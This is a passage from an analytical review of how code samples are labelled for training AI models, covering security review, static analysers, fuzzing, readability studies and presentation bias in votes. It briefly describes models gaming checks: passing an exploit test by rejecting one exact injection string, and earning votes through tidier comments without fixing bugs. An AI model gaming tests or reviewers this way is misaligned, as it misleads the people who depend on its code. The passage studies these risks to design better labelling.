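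Reviewers catch some vulnerabilities in everyday work. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, a 2014 analysis of 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, found 413 vulnerable changes and concluded that review can catch common types of vulnerability. Nobody knows how many others the reviewers missed, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

### Asking reviewers about security

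A labelling scheme should ask about security separately from overall quality, because reviewers who aren't reminded of security will mostly judge something else. But asking is not enough on its own. When Liu and colleagues told developers to judge security, the developers still left 74% of the pairs undecided.

Naming the type of fault turns "Which program is more secure?" into a more specific question, such as "Can a user's input change the database command in either program?" In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), a trained reviewer checked each of 1,080 GPT-4o code samples for one named type of fault, and a second reviewer independently checked 108 of them. Their agreement was 0.94, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

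Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The checklist experiment shows that pointing out a fault doesn't help people who don't understand it, so naming the fault is most useful with reviewers who have learned about that type. Naming it also means that the label "secure" covers only that type of fault. Firouzi and Ghafari's "secure" samples may contain other types, because nobody looked for them.

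Specialists are the obvious choice to judge the types of fault that ordinary reviewers don't know, but they are scarce. Only 12% of the developers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey said security experts review their changes. Since experience alone did not predict accuracy in the study of 30 developers, a designer should choose specialists by how many known vulnerabilities they find rather than by years of experience.

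The usual way of combining votes also needs to change. Suppose three reviewers independently examine a program with an unchecked quantity, and each has the 21% chance of finding it that reviewers had before the warning. The chance that at least two of them report it is:

3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 11%

If three reviewers each have an independent 21% chance of noticing a security flaw, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer is. If one report is enough to flag the code, the chance of catching the flaw rises to 1 − 0.79³, or 51%. This rule also lets through every false alarm, so someone has to check each report. Checking is easier if reviewers must describe an input that would cause harm, since a specialist can then try it.

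### What static analysers catch and miss

A static analyser looks for faults without running the code, and it applies its security checks every time. The simplest ones search for known patterns, such as the use of MD5. Others trace where data goes. In the first version of `find_payslips`, such a tool can mark `employee_id` as coming from outside, follow it into `query` and then into `execute`, and report a fault because nothing along the way has made it safe. In the second version, the ID never enters the text of the command, so the tool has no such fault to report.

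Firouzi and Ghafari compared their reviewers' labels with the results of two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. The reviewers found the named fault in 39% of the samples.

| Tool | Share of vulnerable samples flagged | Share of flagged samples that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools together (a sample counts only if both flag it) | 30% | 76% |

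CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable samples, and about half of Semgrep's alarms were false. These errors don't show up in the overall totals, because Semgrep and the reviewers classified similar shares of the samples as secure (60% and 61%) but often disagreed about which ones.

These figures also give a rough idea of how well the tools would label pairs. They imply that CodeQL flagged about 11% of the secure samples and Semgrep about 32%. Suppose each pair contains one vulnerable and one secure sample, the tool's results for the two are independent, and it prefers a sample only if it flags just the other one. CodeQL would then choose correctly in this share of pairs:

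0.34 × (1 − 0.11) = 30%

The tool would choose wrongly on 7% of pairs (0.66 × 0.11) and leave 63% undecided. Semgrep would be right on about 37% of pairs and wrong on about 15%. Two answers to the same request often have a lot in common, so the tool would probably flag both or neither more often than calculated here.

Large projects provide a harder test. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran several releases of CodeQL and Infer and one version of Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code. Half were vulnerable, and half came from just after a programmer had fixed a vulnerability. The researchers counted the alerts in the files that the fix had changed. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot had more alerts than a randomly chosen fixed one between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, depending on the tool and release, which is about the same as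 chance. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 47.9% of the fixed ones.

This partly reflects how the researchers scored the tools. They counted any alert in a changed file, even if it was unrelated to the vulnerability, and a single general rule produced 63% of Semgrep's alerts. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL gave the same overflow warning before and after the fix, because the fix dealt with an empty header elsewhere in the code. But anyone who labels pairs by counting alerts would make the same mistake. It would be better to discard alerts that apply equally to both samples and check whether the remaining ones concern a real difference.

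An analyser may skip some of the code even when its run appears to have worked. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the tool reported a problem reading the code or ran out of time on part of it, yet recorded the run as a success. When an analyser reports no security problems, the designer should check that it read the whole program before treating the result as evidence of safety.

Analysers do much better when someone has adapted them to the task. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL searches that targeted particular types of fault and that people had checked and corrected beforehand. In a manual check of 40 generated programs, the tool was wrong about three, with one false alarm and two missed faults. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) ran two static analysers on OpenMRS, a medical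 records system with nearly four million lines of code, and judged 98% of the alerts to be correct. In earlier research on three other medical records systems, the figure was between 2% and 26%.

Accuracy varies so widely that a designer can't take an analyser's figure from someone else's study, and the tools' makers often provide little help. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found only nine papers that reported how often the tool flags safe code, and only one that measured whether attackers could exploit the flaws the tool found. A designer should test the tool on a sample of the code it will label.

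### Fuzzing and exploit tests

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signs of trouble. It can reach inputs that no reviewer would think of. If a fuzzer tries random strings of five characters on the unsafe `find_payslips`, drawing from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, about 5% of them will contain an apostrophe. Almost any such string breaks the command and causes a database error. After 100 strings, the chance of having tried at least one with an apostrophe is:

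1 − (94/95)⁵⁰⁰ = 99.5%

The fuzzer needs a sign that something has gone wrong, though. It can easily detect a crash or a database error, but if the attacker's input returns everyone's payslips without an error, the program appears to have worked. To catch this, someone would have to write a rule for which payslips each user may see.

Elder and colleagues tested two related tools that automatically attack a running web application. For one tool, 95% of alerts were correct, and for the other, 9% were. One type of check produced 2,484 of the second tool's 2,597 false alarms, and without that check 69% of the tool's alerts would have been correct. People who explored the application by hand found fewer vulnerabilities than the static analysers did, but more of the severe ones. Every method found some vulnerabilities that the others missed.

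An exploit test runs a known attack to see whether it succeeds. For `find_payslips`, a test could enter `' OR '1'='1` and check that the function returns no payslips. If the function returns any, the test has demonstrated the fault, which is stronger evidence than an analyser's warning. A pass shows only that this one attack failed. A model could pass by writing code that rejects that exact string but is still vulnerable to `' OR '2'='2`.

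Estimates of how well AI models repair vulnerabilities depend partly on what counts as a fix. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password, in which models fully fixed complex vulnerabilities without materially changing the program's behaviour only 26% of the time. A later review criticised the study because some of its prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work. The review found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack supplied with the task. But a patch can block one attack without fully fixing the fault, so the 86% doesn't show how many of the fixes were complete. A designer who trains a model on exploit tests should therefore use several variants of each attack. They should also test the program's normal behaviour, since a function that always returns nothing would block every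 variant.

### AI models that look for vulnerabilities

AI models now find vulnerabilities in widely used software. In November 2026, TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* reported that a model had found security flaws in Java, and Oracle issued a critical update. Models are therefore a natural alternative to annotators who don't know what to look for, but the models' reports need a lot of checking.

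Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security vendor Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same versions of three open-source projects and the same instructions for finding vulnerabilities. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 potential issues were left. Just one of these came from all three models, 20 came from two models each, and 100 came from one model each.

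Accepting only the issues that all three models reported would have kept 1 of 121. As with human reviewers, it makes more sense to collect every report and check each one. The small overlap also suggests that more models, or more runs of the same models, would find more issues, so a program may still be vulnerable even if one model finds nothing.

Checking findings is a large part of judging security. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A designer could ask the model to supply an exploit test with each finding, so that a computer can confirm some findings before a person looks at the rest.

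### Access rules and design

The second version of `find_payslips` is safe from SQL injection, but it returns the payslips of any employee whose ID someone enters. Unless the program has already checked that users can ask only for their own, anyone can read a colleague's payslips by changing a number. The function doesn't show whether that check exists, and some users, such as managers, may be entitled to see other people's payslips. To judge whether the function is secure, a reviewer has to know the organisation's rules and the rest of the program.

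Tools have the same problem. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined 500 false alarms in Java projects and attributed 27.6% of them to missing information about which data the program can trust. Another 29.4% concerned code that was harmless in the setting where it ran. AI models can also find faults in access rules, but GitHub's security team, which uses them for this, still has a researcher check every report (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*).

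The seriousness of a fault can also depend on context. Some of the vulnerabilities that Elder and colleagues found in OpenMRS caused error messages to reveal details of the source code. The project's developers considered these a low priority because the source code is already public. In a bank's private system, the same messages might help an attacker.

Some design choices protect against one attack but weaken protection against another. As Braz and colleagues explain, storing passwords in scrambled form protects users if someone steals the password file, but it rules out some methods of logging in and agreeing on a secret key for a session. An expert can choose between two such programs only if they know which attack matters more for the planned use. If this isn't clear from the request, they should be able to record the assumption behind their choice or decline to choose.

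## Judging readability and maintainability

It takes specialist knowledge to see that `find_payslips` is unsafe, but any programmer can say whether it was easy to read. People often take that answer as a verdict on maintainability too. But how readable code looks, how well people understand it and how much work it takes to change are separate matters. Suppose a user asks for a function that searches recipes by a word in the name, by cooking time or by both. One model writes this:

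```python
def search(recipes, word=None, max_time=None):
    if word and max_time:
        return [r for r in recipes if word in r.name and r.time <= max_time]
    if word:
        return [r for r in recipes if word in r.name]
    if max_time:
        return [r for r in recipes if r.time <= max_time]
    return recipes
```

Another model writes this:

```python
def search(recipes, word=None, max_time=None):
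    found = recipes
    if word:
        found = [r for r in found if word in r.name]
    if max_time:
        found = [r for r in found if r.time <= max_time]
    return found
```

Both functions return the same recipes for every search. A researcher could compare how readable they look by asking programmers to rate them. To compare how well people understand them, the researcher could ask what each returns for a particular search and count the right answers. To compare maintainability, the researcher could time how long someone takes to add a price limit to each.

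The first function has a separate case for each combination of filters, so two filters need four cases, three need eight, and five need 32. The second function needs only one more `if` for each new filter. A reviewer might still find the first function just as readable because each case is simple, and choosing it would do little harm if nobody ever added a filter.

### How readable code looks

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, asked 120 students on computer science courses to rate 100 snippets of Java from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The snippets came from real programs and averaged 7.7 lines. The researchers kept them short so that students would judge the text itself rather than the surrounding program or the difficulty of the problem.

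On average, a student's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the group's average ratings. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which is easier to translate into side-by-side choices. It is the share of pairs that two sets of ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, and here it averaged 0.44. Leaving ties aside, a student therefore agreed with the group about which of two snippets was more readable in this share of pairs:

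(1 + 0.44) / 2 = 72%

Two students would agree with each other less often, because each has their own quirks. If a rating is a shared view plus an independent quirk, the correlation between two students is about 0.55², or 0.30. They would then put roughly 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. One person's vote on readability is therefore a weak guide to another's, though an average of many votes can still be informative.

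Line length and the number of names per line were among the best predictors of the ratings. Name length and the number of loops predicted little, and blank lines mattered more than comments. A statistical model that used only such surface features had a correlation of 0.71 with the group's average rating, higher than the typical student's. The comparison favors the model, since the researchers trained it to predict that average, which smooths out individual quirks.

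Buse and Weimer also found that functions the model scored as less readable were more likely to contain lines that programmers had last changed to fix a bug. But the researchers scored the latest version of each program, after the fixes, so the repairs themselves may have made some of the code harder to read. The finding therefore doesn't establish that readability ratings predict maintenance costs.

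Average ratings can also hide sharp disagreements, so *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) tries to predict individual developers' ratings. It reproduces one of Buse and Weimer's snippets, which some readers gave the top score and others the bottom score. The first group probably liked how short it was, while the others may have disliked its lack of indentation.

Some aspects of readability produce more agreement than others. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) measured agreement among Java developers with similar backgrounds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.81 for whether the code separates its functions logically, 0.80 for nesting and 0.70 for conformity to style guides, but only 0.53 for whether the code uses familiar patterns. That last result makes sense, because what looks familiar depends on what someone has read before. (These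 figures use a different statistic from Buse and Weimer's, so the two sets are not comparable.)

Automatic readability scores are not yet a good replacement for human readers. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers rated 120 AI-written snippets, and existing readability models matched their ratings only to a limited degree.

### Whether readers understand the code

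Someone can find code readable without knowing what it does. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four lines of Java that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. The lines are concise and use meaningful names, but a developer who has never used the library can't tell whether `getCookie(url)` might return nothing or cause an error.

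Scalabrino and colleagues tested understanding with 63 developers, most of them students, who each read up to eight methods from open-source projects. The developers said whether they understood each method and, if so, answered three questions about it. The researchers compared these responses with 121 measurements of the code, its documentation and the developers' experience, including existing readability scores. None of the measurements correlated significantly with the developers' claims to understand or with their answers.

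The 121 measurements were automatic, so this doesn't show that readers' own impressions are useless. But readers can be wrong when they say they understand code. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, call code deceptive if a reader claims to understand it and then fails questions about it. The faulty `n_lists` could easily be deceptive in this way, because its single line looks simple.

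Designers of a labelling scheme can use this test by asking annotators what each sample returns for a given input before they vote. If an annotator answers wrong, the designers have good reason to distrust that vote. However, the questions test understanding only of the behavior they cover, and they take time to write.

De Silva and colleagues also provide some support for asking people to compare code instead of scoring it. They trained statistical models on people's ratings and answers for 150 Java snippets. The models beat simple guessing strategies by at most 33% on average when predicting results for single snippets, and by up to 138% when predicting which of two snippets people would find easier. The researchers think comparison hides some of the noise in individual scores. The evidence is indirect, because the two tasks have different baselines and most of the data were Buse and Weimer's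 readability ratings, not tests of understanding.

Designers should also avoid showing annotators an automatic quality score. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes a randomised experiment in which developers saw a comprehensibility score along with the code. The score had a large effect on how understandable they rated the code, but no significant effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it.

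### What happens when someone else changes the code

Experts can rate maintainability directly. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) describes a dataset that Schnappinger and colleagues published in 2020. In about 2,000 assessments, 70 professional developers rated files from nine Java projects on a four-point scale for readability, understandability, complexity, division into modules and overall maintainability. Individual experts matched the consensus on maintainability with a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, although their ratings varied substantially. Each expert's own rating presumably helped form the consensus, which would raise the score. The ratings are also forecasts, so they can be wrong even when all the experts agree.

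In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured maintenance work directly. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. Another 75 developers then each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. Individual times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. With only 75 developers, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants interrupted their work, and many of the recorded times are participants' own estimates. The study therefore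 gives no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to change, but it can't show that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable.

The second round did reveal differences in structure. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method more complex in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% for unassisted code. The added complexity usually came from the new feature, a cost limit on a search that already handled text and time, much like adding a price limit to the first recipe function above. Developers who extended unassisted code more often passed many separate values between small methods. To predict these differences, a reviewer comparing the first-round solutions side by side would have had to guess that the next feature would involve cost.

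Automatic measures have gaps here too. One first-round developer used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution received the second-highest CodeHealth score in that round. CodeHealth deducts points for design problems in each file and averages the results, so it does not directly penalise volume.

Reviewers seldom ask explicitly for large structural improvements, even though about 75% of review findings concern maintainability in the broad sense. In *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019) looked for six design problems, such as a class that does too many unrelated things, in 21,879 reviews from seven Java projects. They examined 365 cases in which a problem became less severe during a review, and in 95% of them the improvement was a side effect of a request about something else.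 The sample leaves out requests that programmers ignored, so reviewers may notice such problems more often than this suggests. The researchers also cite earlier work in which developers were better at diagnosing design problems visible in the code's wording than those in its structure.

### When experts know the difference and still disagree

The experts in the study by Mokhova and colleagues knew how the two samples in each pair differed. They said which one they would choose in daily work and had no neutral answer. In a pilot, 90 pairs took about an hour, or 40 seconds each. This table gives the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair, on a scale from 0 to 5:

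| How the samples differ | Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions) | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity (how time and memory use grow with the input) | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability (as a formula estimates it) | 442 | 1.49 |

If two people choose independently and evenly among six numbers, there are 36 equally likely combinations. In 6 of them the numbers are equal, in 10 they are one apart, in 8 two apart, in 6 three apart, in 4 four apart and in 2 five apart. The average gap is 70/36, or 1.94. For k options, the general formula is:

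(k² − 1) / (3k), which for six options is (6² − 1) / (3 × 6) = 1.94

The experts' ratings of commenting differed by 1.93 on average, about the same as the 1.94 expected if raters chose independently and used all six numbers equally often. But 1.94 is only a rough baseline, because real raters don't use the numbers equally often. If they chose 0 and 5 each 10% of the time, 1 and 4 each 15%, and 2 and 3 each 25%, independent raters would differ by only 1.61 on average, and the gap of 1.49 for readability would hardly count as agreement. If they used only 0 and 5, equally often, independent raters would differ by 2.5 on average, and the gap for commenting would be a sign of some agreement. Shuffling the real ratings among the pairs and recalculating the gap would give a better baseline.

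The average gap also doesn't show how often two experts would have voted for the same sample. Ratings of 0 and 1 differ by 1, as do ratings of 2 and 3, but the first two are both votes for the first sample, while the other two are votes for different samples.

Since the experts knew what to look at, their disagreements over comments and modularity probably came mostly from differing tastes and partly from rushing. Complexity is less a matter of taste, because one sample can be measurably faster. In one pair, two of the three experts preferred a bubble sort to a merge sort that the researchers had labelled as less complex, which may be reasonable for short lists. Another expert slightly preferred a program whose running time grows exponentially, because its comments were more precise. So experts still weighed other differences even when told which one to look at.

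Mokhova and colleagues also surveyed 25 software engineers, who confirmed that choices about all four qualities depend on the project's requirements. Experts who compare two short snippets without a project must each imagine those requirements, which probably adds to their disagreement.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, do know its requirements. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to solve SWE-bench Verified problems. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told which changes came from AI. They said whether they would accept each change and gave a main reason for any rejection, such as a failure to fix the problem, damage to other code or poor code quality.

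Maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR used this figure to adjust the AI results, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. METR estimates that, even with this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

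The 24 points reflect more than maintainability. Maintainers rejected some of the changes for correctness failures that the tests had missed, either because the change didn't fix the problem or because it broke something else. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR found that it improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so current models may do better.

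The 68% is a reason not to treat one maintainer's verdict as the right answer. On average, the maintainers considered the human changes 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small matters. The maintainers also lacked the projects' usual automatic checks. METR assigned each change to a single maintainer, so the results don't show how often two maintainers of the same project would agree.

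### What a short comparison can settle

In a few minutes, a reviewer can see that `l` is a poor name for a list, that the first recipe search repeats its conditions, or that one sample has much deeper nesting than the other. Other questions require more than the two samples:

| Question | What a reviewer needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is a name confusing, or does the code repeat itself? | The two samples |
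| Does the reader understand the code? | A question with a known answer |
| Is this the right amount of commenting? | The project's rules, or else a personal preference |
| Does the project already have a function that does this? | Access to the rest of the code |
| How hard will the next change be? | The experience of making that change |

Reviewers may need context even to judge repetition. A program might multiply by 0.2 in two places, once for sales tax and once for a salesperson's commission. Replacing both with one shared constant looks tidier, but updating it for a new tax rate would also wrongly change the commission. A reviewer can reliably report that the number appears twice, but has to know what each use means to judge whether the repetition is needless.

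A designer can easily provide some of this context by showing reviewers the project's style guide and the neighbouring files. It also helps to ask narrow questions, such as "Which sample repeats more code?", because another reviewer can check the answer. Reviewers asked "Which is more maintainable?" have to guess about the future. For questions such as how much to comment, the designer can either write a rule or record the answers as preferences, without treating the majority as correct.

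Measuring the effort of later changes takes far longer than collecting preference ratings. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 second-round developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At about two and a half hours per developer, comparing just two kinds of code would take 320 hours. In that time, reviewers judging 90 pairs an hour could produce 28,800 preference ratings. Modification experiments are therefore too slow for labelling individual pairs, but a designer could run one occasionally to check whether code that a reward model scores highly is also easier for newcomers to extend.

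## How style, comments and presentation sway the choice

Reviewers can see the length, layout, names and comments of a piece of code within seconds, but they may need a test or a specialist to judge its correctness or security. In a chat, they can see the explanation around the code just as easily. Quick votes may therefore depend heavily on presentation.

### Choosing between two completions in an editor

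In Copilot Arena, programmers vote by accepting one of two code suggestions. Chi and colleagues designed it so that little except the code would affect the vote. The extension randomises the order of the suggestions and waits for the slower model before showing either. Users can also ignore both and keep typing, which they nearly always did. More than 4.5 million suggestions led to only 11,604 votes.

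Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to accept the top one and nine to accept the bottom one, so Chi and colleagues doubt that people were pressing Tab automatically. But many users may have read the top suggestion, found it good enough and accepted it without comparing the two, and those votes would show only that the suggestion was acceptable.

Even though the order is random, this habit dilutes the results. Suppose some users always take the top suggestion, while the others choose on merit and so pick the top one half the time. The first group must then cast 72% of the votes, because 72% plus half of 28% is 86%. If 70% of the users who do compare prefer model A to model B, A's recorded share of the votes is:

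0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70% = 55.6%

The largest gap on the leaderboard is between DeepSeek Coder, which came top with a score of 0.07, and GPT-4o mini, which came last with −0.15. At that gap, DeepSeek Coder would win about 55% of votes between them. Voters who really compared the two may have had a much clearer preference, but nobody knows how many voters made that comparison.

Users also tended to prefer longer completions. Between two equally rated models, a completion one unit longer on the researchers' normalised scale would win about 55% of the votes. Adjusting for length and delay reordered a few models in the middle of the leaderboard but left its broad tiers unchanged.

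Copilot Arena's leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.62 with chat votes on coding requests, but of 0.10 or less with three benchmarks that score models by running tests. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance, and the tasks also differ, so these figures don't establish that voters ignore correctness. Algorithm problems made up only 18% of Copilot Arena's data, whereas benchmarks often draw on programming contests. Within Copilot Arena, switching from algorithm problems to work on websites and servers substantially changed 31% of the win rates between models, compared with 7% when switching from Python to other languages.

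### What developers value more than model judges do

Mittal and colleagues looked for the qualities behind developers' votes. They used about 500 votes from each of three settings: completions from Copilot Arena, edits that developers requested in their editor, and coding requests in a chat. For each setting, they listed qualities drawn from differences that GPT-4o identified between answers and from three engineers' explanations of their own choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair was better on each quality. It compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers treated a mark as neutral if it changed with the order.

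They then estimated how much each quality counted, using a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing A = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is 1 if A is better on that quality, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal, and each w is the quality's weight. A weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing the better answer by about 1.65. The researchers fitted this formula to the developers' votes and then separately to the verdicts of each of 13 model judges. They report the difference between the two weights, which shows what counts for more with developers than with a judge, but not how much it counts with developers overall. These are some of the largest differences:

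| Setting | Quality | Judge | Judge's weight minus developers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Clear, explicit code | GPT-5 | −0.50 |
| Completions | Expected behaviour and logic | GPT-5 | +0.57 |
| Edits | Clear, explicit code | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.53 |
| Chat | Explanation of the code | GPT-5 | +0.36 |
| Chat | Detail specific to the user's problem | GPT-5 mini | −0.63 |

When choosing completions, developers gave more weight than GPT-5 did to clarity and less to whether the code did what the surrounding file called for. For example, one developer chose a function that spelled out the result for the first item in a list, while five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred a version that left it implicit. In chats, however, developers preferred shorter explanations than the judges did, so they don't simply reward more text.

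Mittal and colleagues use the developers' votes as the standard when they conclude that the judges overvalue functional code in completions. A designer who wants labels for correctness could equally conclude that the developers undervalue functional code. The study can't show which conclusion is right, because GPT-5.1 assessed the code's behaviour by reading it and the analysis included no test results.

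The completion results also cover only about one in seven votes, because the researchers kept just the votes for the bottom suggestion to exclude people who had accepted the top one without looking further. When a group of annotators judged the same pairs, their majority verdict matched the original user's on 25 of 30 completions, 21 of 30 chats and 20 of 30 edits. Some users probably had reasons that weren't visible in the pair, such as plans for the rest of the project.

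### Test scores, instructions and 800,000 votes

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether instruction-following explains votes that test scores don't. They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping lines to 79 characters or documenting functions in a given format. They checked 27 of these with a linter, a static analyser that looks for style violations and common mistakes.

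The researchers gave 31 models two scores. The test score is the share of programming tasks on which a model's code passed the tests, and the instruction score is the share on which it obeyed one added instruction. They then combined the two and compared the result with the models' ratings on Arena's chat leaderboard, which rest on more than 800,000 votes on coding requests:

combined score = w × instruction score + (1 − w) × test score

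On everyday programming tasks, the combined score matched the ratings best with a w of 40% by Pearson correlation and 70% by Spearman correlation. Pearson measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman compares only the rankings. The best weights for contest problems were similar. On everyday tasks, the instruction score alone predicted the ratings better than the test score alone, while the reverse was true on contest problems.

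These weights don't measure how much of a voter's decision depends on instructions, because a score's influence also depends on how widely it varies. If instruction scores varied twice as widely as test scores, a 40% weight would give them more influence than tests, because 0.4 × 2 is greater than 0.6 × 1. The best mixture will always do at least as well as either score alone, since w can be 0% or 100%, although Zhong and colleagues report that it did clearly better. The voters were also judging answers to their own requests, not to these 30 instructions. A model that respects a line limit probably follows other requests well too, and voters may have noticed that.

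### Why a good ranking doesn't show that voters see errors

Each model in such a correlation is one data point, with a rating averaged over many votes. This average can be right even if voters never notice a bug.

Suppose one model writes correct code for 80% of requests and a second model for 60%, independently of each other. The first also writes tidier code, so voters choose its answer 70% of the time, whether or not it works. The votes rank the two models in the same order as the tests do. But this is what happens in 100 pairs:

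| Which program is correct | Pairs | Votes for the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model's | 32 | 22.4 |
| Only the second model's | 12 | 3.6 |
| Both | 48 | – |
| Neither | 8 | – |

In the 44 pairs with exactly one correct program, voters choose it 26 times (59%). In the 12 pairs where the faulty program is tidier, they choose the faulty program 70% of the time. These errors hardly matter for a leaderboard, but they matter for a reward model because it learns from individual pairs. *SWE-IF*'s correlations are compatible with voters seeing most bugs or none at all.

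### How comments affect a verdict on correctness

Comments are a good test of presentation because they can make code look better without changing what it does. Liu and colleagues tested two preference models, which pick the better of two code samples and were trained on code without comments. When the researchers left comments in the test pairs, one model's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and the other's fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the second model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy in judging speed and security barely changed.

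Liu and colleagues suspect that attractive comments made faulty code convincing. But the models judging the code may also have struggled because they were trained on code without comments. Of two versions trained with comments, one scored only 52.1% on correctness when tested with comments. The other scored 60.5%, slightly better than without them, but its accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2%. The test pairs may also have exaggerated the effect, because people wrote the correct samples and models wrote the incorrect ones. If those models commented their code more heavily, a preference for comments would have favored the wrong sample.

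It is unclear how far this applies to people, because the developers in the same study saw no comments. In a related test on prose, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and models, and found a bias towards answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. For code, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues) found that slightly longer variable names were enough to make model judges more favourable.

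### A preference or a stand-in

One explanation for these results is that style is part of what users want. Someone who accepts a completion has to read it again later, so choosing the clearer one makes sense even if both work. A chapter in a Manning textbook argues that people get lasting value from style and that style is intertwined with information. On this view, a vote for well-presented code is a correct label for the user's preference, even though experts who compare comments disagree almost as much as random raters would.

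The other explanation is that reviewers use style to judge qualities they can't see. In the example with 100 pairs, a voter who always chose the model with tidier code would be right in 32 of the 44 pairs with only one correct program, or 73%, without checking anything. But this would stop working if the second model learned to write equally tidy code without fixing its bugs. Training on such votes encourages that, since improving comments is usually easier than removing errors.

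Even a small share of votes swayed by presentation may bias a model trained on them. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting in chat answers, found that biased examples could significantly bias a preference model even when they made up less than 1% of the data.

Both explanations are probably true of many votes, but a plain choice between A and B doesn't show which applies. A designer therefore has to decide what the label is for before removing the influence of style.

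### Removing comments and using linters

Removing comments before reviewers see the code prevents faulty code from gaining votes through polished explanations. But users care about comments, and reviewers sometimes need them to judge correctness. In the experiment with the faulty discount, reviewers had to compare the code with its documentation to find the bug. Similarly, with a comment that `count` must be at least 1, a reviewer would know that `last_items` isn't meant to handle zero. A designer could hide comments when asking about correctness and restore them when asking about readability, though this takes more time.

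A linter can replace votes on conventions altogether, but its results would favour the wrong one of the two functions from the beginning. A typical Python linter with documentation checks would flag `last` for missing documentation, the easily misread name `l`, and an `if` with its action on the same line. It would flag nothing in `last_items`.

Linters also can't check whether a comment is true or a name suits its purpose. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such checks don't capture maintainability or elegance. In their experiments, adding five of their instructions to a request lowered the share of programs that passed the tests by about 6% on average, in relative terms, although none of the instructions concerned what the code should do. A designer who rewards a model for passing a linter should therefore keep testing whether its code works.

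A milder option is to run both samples through an automatic formatter before showing them. This removes differences in spacing and line breaks but leaves names and comments unchanged. It also removes deliberate layout, such as numbers lined up as a table.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Statistical control leaves the samples as they are and corrects the ratings afterwards. It adds presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula:

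P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + c × d)))

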